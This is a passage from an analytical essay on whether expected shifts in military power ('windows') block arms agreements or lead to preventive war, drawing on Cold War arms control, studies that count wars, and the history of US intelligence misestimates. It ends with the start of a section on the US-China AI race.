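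The two governments were near parity overall, but each led in some areas. The United States slowed the growth of Soviet launchers, and the Soviet Union avoided a race in missile defence. Soviet leaders also wanted recognition as equals. According to Cameron, the economist Thomas Schelling later complained that arms control had gone wrong after 1972 because negotiators argued over numbers while missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads. These unregulated improvements produced the next window, the supposed vulnerability of American silos.

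### What happened to SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, when fear for American silos was near its peak, so a predicted window of vulnerability did not stop the two governments from agreeing. The treaty set equal ceilings, starting at 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers on each side. The Joint Chiefs took the danger to the silos seriously and still supported the treaty as a modest but useful step. It limited the largest Soviet missile, which could have carried more warheads, to ten, and it allowed the United States to build the MX.

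Ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate. Nitze and other critics complained that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep heavy missiles of a kind the United States did not have. Senators also doubted whether the United States could detect violations, because the Iranian revolution had shut down listening posts it used to monitor Soviet missile tests. In November the Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty by only nine votes to six. On 20 December ten of the seventeen members of the Armed Services Committee endorsed a report against it, and the rest abstained.

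The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan a few days later, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off the debate. The invasion ended any chance of ratification, but the treaty was already in trouble, and nobody can know whether it would have passed without the invasion. The argument over vulnerability, doubts about verification and a dispute in September 1979 over Soviet troops in Cuba probably all lost it votes.

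Reagan had campaigned against SALT II and believed in the window of vulnerability, yet his administration broadly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986. If freezing forces at those levels had been as dangerous as critics said, he should have abandoned the limits much sooner.

### The missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any target in Western Europe. NATO had no comparable missiles on land. In December 1979 it decided to deploy 572 American ones from late 1983 while offering to negotiate. The Soviet lead would now start to shrink in late 1983, and in March 1982 Brezhnev announced a freeze on SS-20s in the European part of the Soviet Union and invited NATO to cancel its plans. NATO rejected a freeze that would have left it with no such missiles. The United States proposed that both sides give them up entirely, but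 the Soviet Union refused because only it had any to destroy. Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles arrived.

The talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and the United States fewer than 900. Supporters of the American deployment could reasonably claim that it gave the Soviet Union a reason to trade away its own missiles. But the deployment first ended the talks, and reaching agreement took four more years and a new Soviet leader.

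Coe and Vaynman put more weight on verification, because satellites could not track mobile missiles. In the first round the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. In the second round it proposed inspecting only one missile factory on each side. A sensor would check whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but American officials thought the arrangement would catch enough.

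The new procedures made a treaty possible, but they do not fully explain why the Soviet Union accepted them. How dangerous inspections seemed also depended partly on who was in charge. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, Soviet leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Gorbachev was more willing than his predecessors to overrule the generals.

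### Which explanation fits?

| Negotiation | Who was ahead | Who expected to gain | Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Soviet Union | No agreement | Follower refused to stay behind |
| Full test ban, 1958–60 | United States | Disputed | No treaty | Weak detection and distrust |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | United States | United States, underground | Treaty | Leader kept its advantage; shared fear of a German bomb |
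| Freeze proposal, 1964 | United States | Soviet Union | No agreement | Follower refused to stay behind |
| SALT I, 1972 | Each in some weapons | Soviet Union in launchers, United States in defences | Two agreements | Rough parity, satellites and Congress |
| SALT II, 1979 | Roughly equal | Soviet Union, according to critics | Signed, not ratified | Parity, then American politics |
| Missiles in Europe, 1981–83 | Soviet Union | United States | No agreement | Follower refused to stay behind |
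| Missiles in Europe, 1985–87 | Soviet Union in numbers | Neither clearly | Treaty | New inspections and Gorbachev |

The claim that windows block arms agreements and the claim that the side that is ahead seeks them describe the same bargaining. In 1964 and 1982, the side that was ahead offered a freeze, and the side that expected to catch up refused. The Baruch Plan roughly fits this pattern. The 1958 test-ban talks fit less well, because the side that was behind proposed the halt and many officials on the side that was ahead resisted it.

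Parity helped arms control, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. The partial test ban came when the United States was far ahead, and SALT II failed in the Senate despite equal limits. With so few cases, the success of SALT I is only limited evidence that parity makes agreement more likely.

Coe and Vaynman's account explains the form of the treaties well. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the 1987 INF Treaty needed carefully limited inspections. They also argue that domestic opposition arises because governments refuse inspections thorough enough to satisfy their rivals' hawks. This argument does not fit SALT II, because perfect monitoring would not have answered Nitze's complaint about the size of Soviet missiles. It does not fit the ABM Treaty either, because American demands rose and fell with what Congress would fund.

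The advantages governments expected to gain also affected what they agreed to limit. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, and SALT I left out missiles with multiple warheads, both areas of American strength. The 1987 INF Treaty did not cover cruise missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the United States also wanted to keep.

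## How often do closing windows lead to war?

The superpowers passed through several windows without fighting each other, but one rivalry cannot show how often a closing window leads to war. Political scientists have also studied older wars, analysed statistics and run laboratory experiments. In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states take advantage of such windows. He was fairly sceptical about the danger, although his earlier research on brinkmanship had found that fear of decline was a major reason governments provoked several crises.

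Historians also disagreed. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Trachtenberg observed that most diplomatic historians thought such military calculations played a very marginal role.

### Van Evera's three cases

In 1999 Van Evera tried to test whether windows cause war by examining Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954. The most direct test would compare many countries and periods to see whether war is more common where windows are larger, but he left that out because measuring windows across history would have taken an enormous effort. If the theory is right, governments that see a large window should consider attacking, distrust agreements and rush their diplomacy, and more so as the window grows. Their leaders should give the coming shift in power as the reason. Officials who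 think the window is large should also favour riskier policies than officials who think it is small.

Japan fits this pattern well. Besides the American shipbuilding programme, it faced an American oil embargo from July 1941 that left it with enough oil for two years at most. Japanese leaders cited both when they argued for war. They were also in a hurry. On 30 October two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Prime Minister Tojo insisted on a decision within two days. At their top policy meetings, the leaders apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

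Van Evera uses the German case to compare windows with ideology as explanations for war. Hitler's ideology called for conquest in the east, but in 1940 he attacked France and the Low Countries first. He told his generals that Germany's military advantage was fading and that France would strike once he was fighting the Soviet Union. Germany had spent about twice as much on arms as Britain and France combined in 1937 and 1938, but they were catching up by 1939. Van Evera concludes that windows explain the western wars better than ideology does. However, much of this evidence comes from arguments Hitler made to reluctant generals, so it may show what he thought would persuade them rather than his own reasons for attacking.

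The American case goes partly against the theory. The United States became bolder as its forces grew, but it did not start a preventive war, which Van Evera counts as a failed prediction. He thinks the window was only medium-sized, because American leaders expected to fall from superiority to parity, not to inferiority, and they thought a war would be costly and unpopular with allies. He says such a window can lead a state to risk war but not to start one.

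Van Evera thinks perhaps ten of the wars he surveyed would not have started without a window or the belief that one existed. His cases make it hard to dismiss windows as a cause of war. But he chose Germany and Japan partly because their windows were so large, and both ended up at war, so these two cases cannot show what usually happens when a window is closing.

### Counting the wars

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, put his best estimate of the share of wars between states that were pre-emptive or preventive at 29 per cent. He used a standard list of 79 such wars from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties, and a separate database of which states wanted to change the existing order (revisionist states) and which wanted to keep it. He coded a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state content with the existing order attacked a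 revisionist one, reasoning that it would do so only to head off a threat. Depending on the coding rules, the share ranged from 19 to 33 per cent.

The rule is crude. It cannot separate pre-emption from prevention, because the databases do not record how imminent a threat was, and its basic form misses revisionist states that attack because they fear decline, as Japan did in 1941. Lindley also found that the states that started pre-emptive and preventive wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked. He takes this as a sign of desperation. But Levy says that weak states rarely fight preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is still growing, and treats Japan as an important exception. Either such wars are more common than Levy thinks, or the rule is counting other kinds of war.

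Pre-emptive wars seem to be much rarer. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three among 67 wars since 1815: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He concluded that such wars "almost never happen". Van Evera replied that a cause of three major wars in 180 years should be taken seriously, and that few wars have a single sufficient cause. His own list, also short, left out China and added Hitler's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries and probably the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. If Reiter's count and Lindley's are both roughly right, most of the wars in Lindley's 29 per cent were preventive.

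### The windows that nobody counts

Lindley's figure is a share of wars, so we can't tell from it what share of windows end in war. His best estimate amounts to about 23 wars in 182 years. That would be about one in nine windows if there were 200 in that time, or about one in ninety if there were 2,000. Nobody has a reliable count of windows, because historians write far more about the decisions that led to wars than about years in which a government watched a rival grow and did nothing.

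Some known cases of restraint involved very large shifts in power. Levy points out that Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century. Germany did not attack France in 1905, when France's ally Russia was weak after losing to Japan. In the 1930s Britain and France allowed Germany to rearm. According to Levy, Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, which made waiting look sensible. Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, adds that when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, British leaders feared that force would not solve the problem and would leave an unstable peace.

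Looking only at wars also makes preventive motives seem stronger than they were. A government that has gone to war has to justify it, and nobody can disprove the claim that a later war would have been worse. Early in 1918, for example, the former German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg said that the world war had been preventive "in a certain sense", but by then he had good reason to present it as a response to danger.

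Most windows very likely pass without war, because rival states are always growing at different rates and buying weapons at different times, yet major wars are rare. This is less certain for the largest windows, such as Japan's in 1941, because there are so few of them.

### Do expected shifts predict attacks?

A statistical study can avoid much of the selection problem by including pairs of states that stayed at peace, but shifts in power are hard to measure. Levy criticises statistical studies of these shifts, such as Douglas Lemke's from 2003, for relying on a single index. The usual index, which Lindley also uses, combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, the number of soldiers and military spending. Levy recommends measuring military, economic and demographic strength separately, and collecting data on the sudden jumps that such an index misses.

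Another difficulty is that the index records only what has already happened, while preventive war depends on what leaders expect. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) used a statistical model to forecast each state's power and estimate its future chance of winning a war. They found that when a state's estimated future chance of winning rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This is some of the best evidence that windows raise the risk of war, because it covers states in general and not only famous wars.

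But war can become more likely and still be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals normally have a 0.5 per cent chance of war each year, and that a ten-year window doubles it. The chance of war over the decade rises from about 5 per cent to about 10 per cent, so about nine in ten such windows still close peacefully. The forecasts in Bell and Johnson's study also come from a model, and may be quite different from what leaders expected. For example, a model given accurate data on Soviet missiles in 1960 would not have predicted the missile gap that people in Washington feared.

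Other research suggests that the kind of power shift matters. In the model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), an unlikely but extreme shift is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one. A small chance that a rival will acquire a decisive weapon could therefore be more alarming than the near certainty that its economy will grow a little faster. The paper also finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, even though expensive borrowing should discourage a government from fighting. The evidence for this comes from adding debt to Lemke's study of pairs of major powers, over the years 1816 to 1992.

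Slow economic change is probably less dangerous, and Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued in 1980 that the rising state is more likely than the declining one to start the war. If they are right, some wars during power shifts have little to do with stopping a rival's rise.

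### Commitment problems in the laboratory

Experimenters can remove the uncertainty about what caused a conflict because they control how power shifts. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* studies a bargaining game in which players divide a resource over repeated rounds while their bargaining strength changes. His model predicts that when power is shifting, players waste more on conflict the more likely another round is. His experiments supported this prediction, which contrasts with most research on repeated games, where people cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

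The earlier example shows why. With a discount factor of 0.9, war was worth 4 to the declining state and peace at most 1. With a factor of 0.8, the whole prize is worth 5 instead of 10, and war is worth 0.7 × 5 − 3 = 0.5. The state now prefers peace, because it cares less about the future and so has less to lose from decline.

Tingley's result fits Levy's point that elected leaders suffer politically for a war fought now but can leave the harm from waiting to their successors. This may make democracies less willing to fight preventive wars, though Levy rejects the stronger claim that they never do. He also cites psychological research showing that people often take large risks to avoid a loss, which may make leaders more willing to fight. Tingley's experiment had modest stakes, so it cannot show which tendency would be stronger in a cabinet deciding on war. It does show that the commitment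 problem can affect real people as well as the perfectly rational states in Fearon's model.

### Why motives are hard to code

Any count of preventive wars depends on judgements about why governments attacked, and scholars disagree about this even in well-documented cases. Reiter calls China's entry into the Korean War pre-emptive. *Putin's Preventive War*, an article about the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, calls China's entry preventive, because China wanted to stop the United States from uniting Korea and putting troops on the Chinese border. Van Evera calls it an opportunistic first strike, because China saw that American forces were badly deployed and that it could surprise them. China could have had all three motives at once, but databases usually record only one for each case.

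Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, calls the Iraq war of 2003 a preventive war, aimed at stopping Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Levy would call it preventive only if the preventive motive was the main cause. The public case for the war cannot settle that, because it shows what American leaders thought would win support. They may have had other aims, such as replacing a hostile government or demonstrating American power after the attacks of September 2001.

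Iraq also raises a problem for statistical studies. It had no active nuclear programme in 2003, so a researcher who measured its actual prospects would find no large shift in power coming and might not count the war as preventive, while one who measured American fears would. Debs and Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, suggest that this mismatch between fears and actual prospects may be common. In their model, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely the target was not arming, because the threat of war has already deterred most governments that would have armed.

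Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is harder still. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that Vladimir Putin feared Ukraine would join NATO and permanently shift the balance against Russia. The United States and its allies were training and arming Ukrainian forces, so a later attack would have been harder. Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, similarly said Putin saw military action as the best remaining way to keep Ukraine from moving closer to the West, and thought it would become more difficult with time.

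This was probably not the whole motive. NATO said in 2008 that Ukraine would become a member, but had never set a date. In July 2021 Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian provinces. A leader who wanted to rebuild an empire could have done the same even if no window had been closing. But the two motives are compatible, since a leader who believes that Ukraine belongs to Russia would be more afraid of losing it permanently.

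The article acknowledges that historians will argue over strategy and ideology. It openly assumes the theory is valid and uses it to make sense of incomplete facts. That is a reasonable way to interpret an obscure decision, but it means Ukraine cannot count as independent evidence for the theory.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments' responses to a rival's nuclear programme may be the best place to look for preventive motives, because a first bomb increases a state's power so sharply. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including plans that were never carried out reduces the selection problem but does not remove it, because some governments keep better records of their plans than others do and release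 more of those records.

They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had already fought the target violently, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the target was highly autocratic. The coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result, which confirms the calculation but not the judgements about which attack plans were serious.

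Attacks were uncommon. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of these were raids during wars begun for other reasons, such as the Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway. Governments considered attacks on many other occasions but held back. The data end before Israel bombed a nuclear facility in Syria in 2007 and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

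### Does nuclear retaliation lower the risk?

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of military retaliation did not deter these attacks. This is consistent with the claim that nuclear weapons discourage preventive war, because most of the targets had no nuclear weapons yet and could retaliate only by conventional means.

The Cold War offers some support too. Levy suggests, following Dale Copeland, that a shift in power is more dangerous when two states are much stronger than all the others. A declining state then has few strong allies to turn to and less reason to fear that a third power will exploit its losses. By that reasoning, the United States and the Soviet Union should have been unusually likely to fight. They didn't, and the prospect of nuclear retaliation is an obvious explanation. The war in Ukraine fits the same pattern. Russia invaded a country that had no nuclear weapons and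 was outside NATO, but avoided attacking NATO, which has nuclear weapons, even though the alliance was supplying Ukraine.

This evidence is thin because few pairs of nuclear rivals have existed. Fear of retaliation also cannot explain every case of restraint. The United States let China test a bomb in 1964, even though China could not hit any American city. A second-strike force probably lowers the risk of preventive war, but the historical evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that windows raise the risk, and much weaker than the evidence that most windows pass without war.

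## How often were the windows real, and why were they misjudged?

Most windows close without a war, and several of the best-known Cold War windows were not real. The table applies the capability, consequence and intention checks to the cases already described.

| Window | Favoured side | Capability: did the shift happen? | Consequence: was it large enough to matter? | Intention: was the favoured side ready to use it? |
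|---|---|---|---|---|
| American monopoly, 1945–49 | United States | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Bomber gap, 1955–57 | Soviet Union | No | Did not arise | No sign of it |
| SAC's exposed bases, 1957–61 | Soviet Union | Bases weak, but few missiles to hit them | Doubtful | No sign of it |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Soviet Union | No | Did not arise | No sign of it |
| Soviet position after 1961 | United States | Yes | Unclear | No sign of it |
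| China's bomb, 1963–64 | United States | Yes | Doubtful | Considered, then rejected |
| American silos, 1970s | Soviet Union | Partly, and late | No | No |

No window passes all three checks. In all three cases that clearly pass the first check, the United States was the favoured side. The Soviet advantages that Americans feared either did not exist or were later or smaller than predicted. Americans misjudged them partly because they could count their own weapons but had to guess at Soviet ones.

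This list is too small to give a general rate. The cases are also famous partly because Americans argued about them so bitterly, so an accurate forecast that caused no argument would probably not be on the list. Americans also badly underestimated their rival twice, over the first Soviet bomb and the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s.

### The first Soviet bomb

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast from October 1946, when the CIA's predecessor predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to produce an atomic bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 analysts had narrowed the most probable date to mid-1953, late in the original range, and thought mid-1950 the earliest date at which a bomb was "remotely possible" (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days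 before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

Some of the best-informed people made worse forecasts. General Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in secret. Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected a Soviet bomb in about five years. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been, and that the United States and its allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. But he did not allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice the civilian economy, and he seems to have ignored the help from Soviet spies in his own project.

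CIA analysts relied on estimates of uranium supply too. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore. But an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons a month. The analysts knew this, but decided that a programme of that size was impossible because they believed the Soviet Union lacked the ore. They did not know that it had been mining deposits in the Urals.

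Gordin thinks the forecasts were also too vague to check properly. Many people said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1949. Some may have meant five years until a working reactor, others until a test or a useful stockpile. Because the forecasts gave the same number, they seemed to confirm each other even when the reasons behind them conflicted.

The mistake may have made preventive war less tempting. The bargaining theory implies that leaders who expect their monopoly to last until 1953 have less reason to hurry than leaders who expect it to end in 1949.

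### The missiles Americans did not expect

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, challenged the belief that the United States always exaggerated Soviet forces. He collected 51 long-range predictions that American defence secretaries had made to Congress between 1962 and 1971, and compared each with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the predicted date. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only two cases, and the top of the range in only nine.

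| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Midpoint too high | Average midpoint as share of actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

These shares make the predictions look better than they were, because each total includes launchers that Americans could already see. Wohlstetter estimated that the number of ICBMs added beyond those was, on average, three times the midpoint of the predicted increase.

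In April 1965, when the Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs, Robert McNamara said there was no sign that it wanted a force as large as the American one. In October 1972 it had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a national estimate posted by The Black Vault. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that analysts in the 1960s tended to underestimate the Soviet force because they did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

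Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two critics of the arms build-up, replied alongside Wohlstetter's second article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). They said he was attacking a claim few analysts made, that the overestimates were invariable, and that he had counted only launchers and bombers. Over the same years, American officials expected Soviet missiles to become accurate and carry separately aimed warheads sooner than they did. McNamara said in 1967 that China might test a long-range missile that year, but Halperin and Stone wrote that it did not test one until 1973. They also said officials could still make a small threat look large by choosing which secrets to release.

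Paul Nitze, who broadly agreed with Wohlstetter, recalled another overestimate, a forecast that the Soviet Union would deploy about 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100. The forecast was one reason the United States put several warheads on each missile, and Nitze thought this led Soviet leaders to conclude that so large a defence would not work. If he was right, the forecast was wrong partly because the United States acted on it.

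Wohlstetter's evidence refutes the claim that Americans always overestimated. But most of his 51 predictions missed the same build-up, so they are not independent tests. They also start in 1962, just after the missile gap proved false. Halperin and Stone suggested a pattern that fits both the overestimates and the underestimates. Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make a breakthrough, then too quick to expect mass production, and then surprised at how long the production went on.

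### The race with Germany

Before the Cold War, the United States had already raced to build a weapon that its rival was barely pursuing. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The American project continued at full speed, and in 1944 it cost 0.4 per cent of the country's output.

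When the Americans captured the physicist Werner Heisenberg, his team had never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Steury's passing claim that he was on the verge of building a bomb is therefore hard to accept.

The Bulletin's article argues that the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. German physicists had discovered fission, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster. The case for hurrying was much weaker by late 1944, when American investigators following the Allied armies found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued, and the United States used the weapon against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Soviet spies also stole information from the project, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

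### Why the estimates went wrong

Analysts often inferred what Soviet leaders wanted from what Soviet factories could make. In a 1968 review included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, explained that his colleagues predicted a large, steady ICBM build-up because the Soviet Union was capable of one and the missiles seemed valuable to its strategy. But Soviet leaders apparently considered about 200 ICBMs an adequate deterrent in the early 1960s, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022).

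Guessing at intentions could be just as misleading. Wohlstetter thought the later underestimates arose because Americans believed a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed and would stop there. In both periods, Americans filled gaps in the evidence with their own ideas about what a sensible government would build.

Worst-case planning pushed the estimates upwards. Garthoff says intelligence officers leaned towards the most dangerous plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". In the late 1940s and early 1950s, they usually estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to attack in 18 months to two years, and they kept moving the date later. In 1954, they predicted that the Soviet Union, whose air force had never refuelled a bomber in flight, would have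 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, but it never had more than about 70.

The pressure to assume the worst also affected judgements of Soviet intentions. In 1950 the CIA thought that even having 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviet Union to attack. The State Department's intelligence bureau and all the military intelligence offices disagreed, and the CIA abandoned the view two months later. Nitze's team used the figure of 200 bombs in NSC-68 but left out the CIA's reassuring judgement.

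The armed services had an interest in the estimates of Soviet weapons. Gordin says the Air Force expected an early Soviet bomb, which would make its bombers more important, while the Navy expected a late one. In June 1961 the Air Force was still predicting up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. But such interests cannot explain all the errors. The predictions Wohlstetter studied came from defence secretaries who were asking Congress for money, and they should have erred on the high side if budgets had been the main influence.

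Soviet secrecy made all these errors possible. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, drafted a note explaining that analysts were on "reasonably firm ground" about how Soviet missiles performed, because they could monitor the tests. They had only fragments of information about production and deployment. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too important to leave them out.

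The Soviet government exploited this uncertainty. In November 1947 Vyacheslav Molotov hinted that the Soviet Union already knew the secret of the bomb, nearly two years before its first test. After the test the government kept quiet about it, perhaps to avoid provoking an attack before it had a stockpile. But Americans could not dismiss everything they heard from Moscow. In January 1960 Khrushchev correctly said that his armed forces had 3.6 million people, when American analysts had estimated 4.3 million.

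Election campaigns seem to have distorted how politicians used the estimates more than the estimates themselves. According to Stoertz's review, the intelligence agencies did not publish their figures or compare them with American programmes. Politicians on both sides made those comparisons using whatever had become public. The agencies' main forecast for mid-1961 hardly changed between February 1960 and the election that November, so there is little sign that the campaign affected it.

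Analysts also overcorrected for their last mistake. In the three years before Sputnik, they expected the first Soviet ICBMs to become operational in 1960 or 1961, which was close to right. But the first test flight came earlier than they expected, and the shock led them to move the operational date up to 1958 or 1959. After satellites exposed the missile gap as an error, officials became reluctant to predict large Soviet forces, and Wohlstetter found that they learned little from underestimating those forces year after year. Team B then attacked the low estimates, and the next set overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Other things changed as well, so the sequence does not prove that each error caused the next.

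### What corrected the errors?

Photographs did the most to correct these misjudgments, but the correction took years. Belief in the bomber gap lasted about three years, and belief in the missile gap lasted almost four. In a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Howard Stoertz said the United States could not search enough of the Soviet Union to settle whether there was a missile gap until after Kennedy took office.

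The underestimates of the 1960s persisted for a decade despite good photographs, because photographs could not show what the Soviet government would order next. The error about missile accuracy lasted even longer in public because outsiders could not check the figures against Soviet records until *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* appeared in 2008.

Recorded dissents preserved better answers but persuaded few people. The Army and Navy estimates of Soviet missiles were closest to the truth, but a reader in 1960 could not easily tell that their footnotes deserved more weight than the Air Force's. Asking for evidence worked better in the dispute over Khrushchev's troop numbers. Allen Dulles ordered a new estimate, and CIA analysts pressed each service to justify its figures. Many of the figures had little evidence behind them, and before the end of 1960 the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's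 number was "substantially correct".

Inspectors could have learned things that photographs did not show, but the superpowers did not admit each other's missile inspectors until 1988. The nearest thing to an early inspection was the Allied search for evidence of a German atomic bomb. The Allies quickly found out that Germany did not have one, because they had occupied the laboratories, but they still continued the bomb programme they had started out of fear of a German bomb.

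### Was overestimating good insurance?

The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", defended overestimating in his reply to Wohlstetter. He recalled that about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, and he compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. Because people insure their houses against much smaller risks, he thought Eisenhower had been wrong not to do more, even though the gap did not exist.

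Alsop's odds are far too high. The share of analysts who believe something is not the probability that it is true, and a disaster would have required the Soviet Union to build the missiles, attack, and succeed. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that it had enough missiles, a 10 per cent chance that it would then attack, and a 50 per cent chance that the attack would disarm the United States. The risk of disaster would be 1.5 per cent. That is still high enough to justify spending a lot of money, so Alsop's argument holds even with the lower odds.

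The comparison with fire insurance also fails because building missiles can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Garthoff says American analysts almost never considered that Soviet forces might be partly a response to American ones. If new American missiles removed the whole 1.5 per cent risk but frightened Soviet leaders into steps that created a 1 per cent risk of war, the United States would lose two-thirds of the benefit. The Soviet missiles in Cuba suggest that this kind of risk was real.

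Analysts disagree about how often rivals respond this way. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) complains that critics of American nuclear programmes have used the action-reaction argument since the early 1960s with little understanding of the history. Wohlstetter also showed that American spending on strategic forces fell after 1961 while Soviet forces grew, so spending did not simply follow fear. In the 1950s the United States had wasted money on large air defences because it underestimated the Soviet Union and assumed its ICBMs would not arrive before the late 1960s.

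Overestimating a window of vulnerability was most defensible when it led the government to protect its own forces, as with SAC's alert. The Defense Post (2024) notes that Minuteman and Polaris, deployed from 1960, soon made Wohlstetter's 1950s worries about SAC's vulnerability out of date. Buying many more missiles that could destroy Soviet ones was harder to justify as insurance, because it gave the Soviet Union a window of vulnerability of its own.

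The argument also depends on ignorance, so it weakens as evidence arrives. It supported hurrying in 1942 and 1958, when nobody could rule out the worst case. It gave much less support to the same programmes after investigators had searched German laboratories in 1944 and satellites had photographed Soviet missile bases in 1961.

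## Who says that an AI window is closing?

Americans who warn about AI and China usually claim that the American lead is shrinking, that losing it would be decisive, and that the United States should hurry in response. Someone can accept the first claim and still think that the lead matters little, or that hurrying would make the world more dangerous. Many of the warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

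### From AlphaGo to DeepSeek

The first AI "Sputnik moment" was China's. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, later described these matches as China's Sputnik moment. Two months after Ke Jie lost, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. But the government had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, so Ke Jie's defeat probably strengthened an existing policy.

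The 2017 plan then alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from May 2026, dates their fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best that OpenAI then offered the public, although DeepSeek had far fewer advanced chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. The comparison fits because R1, like Sputnik, proved less than many people feared. It showed that a Chinese company could follow the leaders closely, but not that it had overtaken them.

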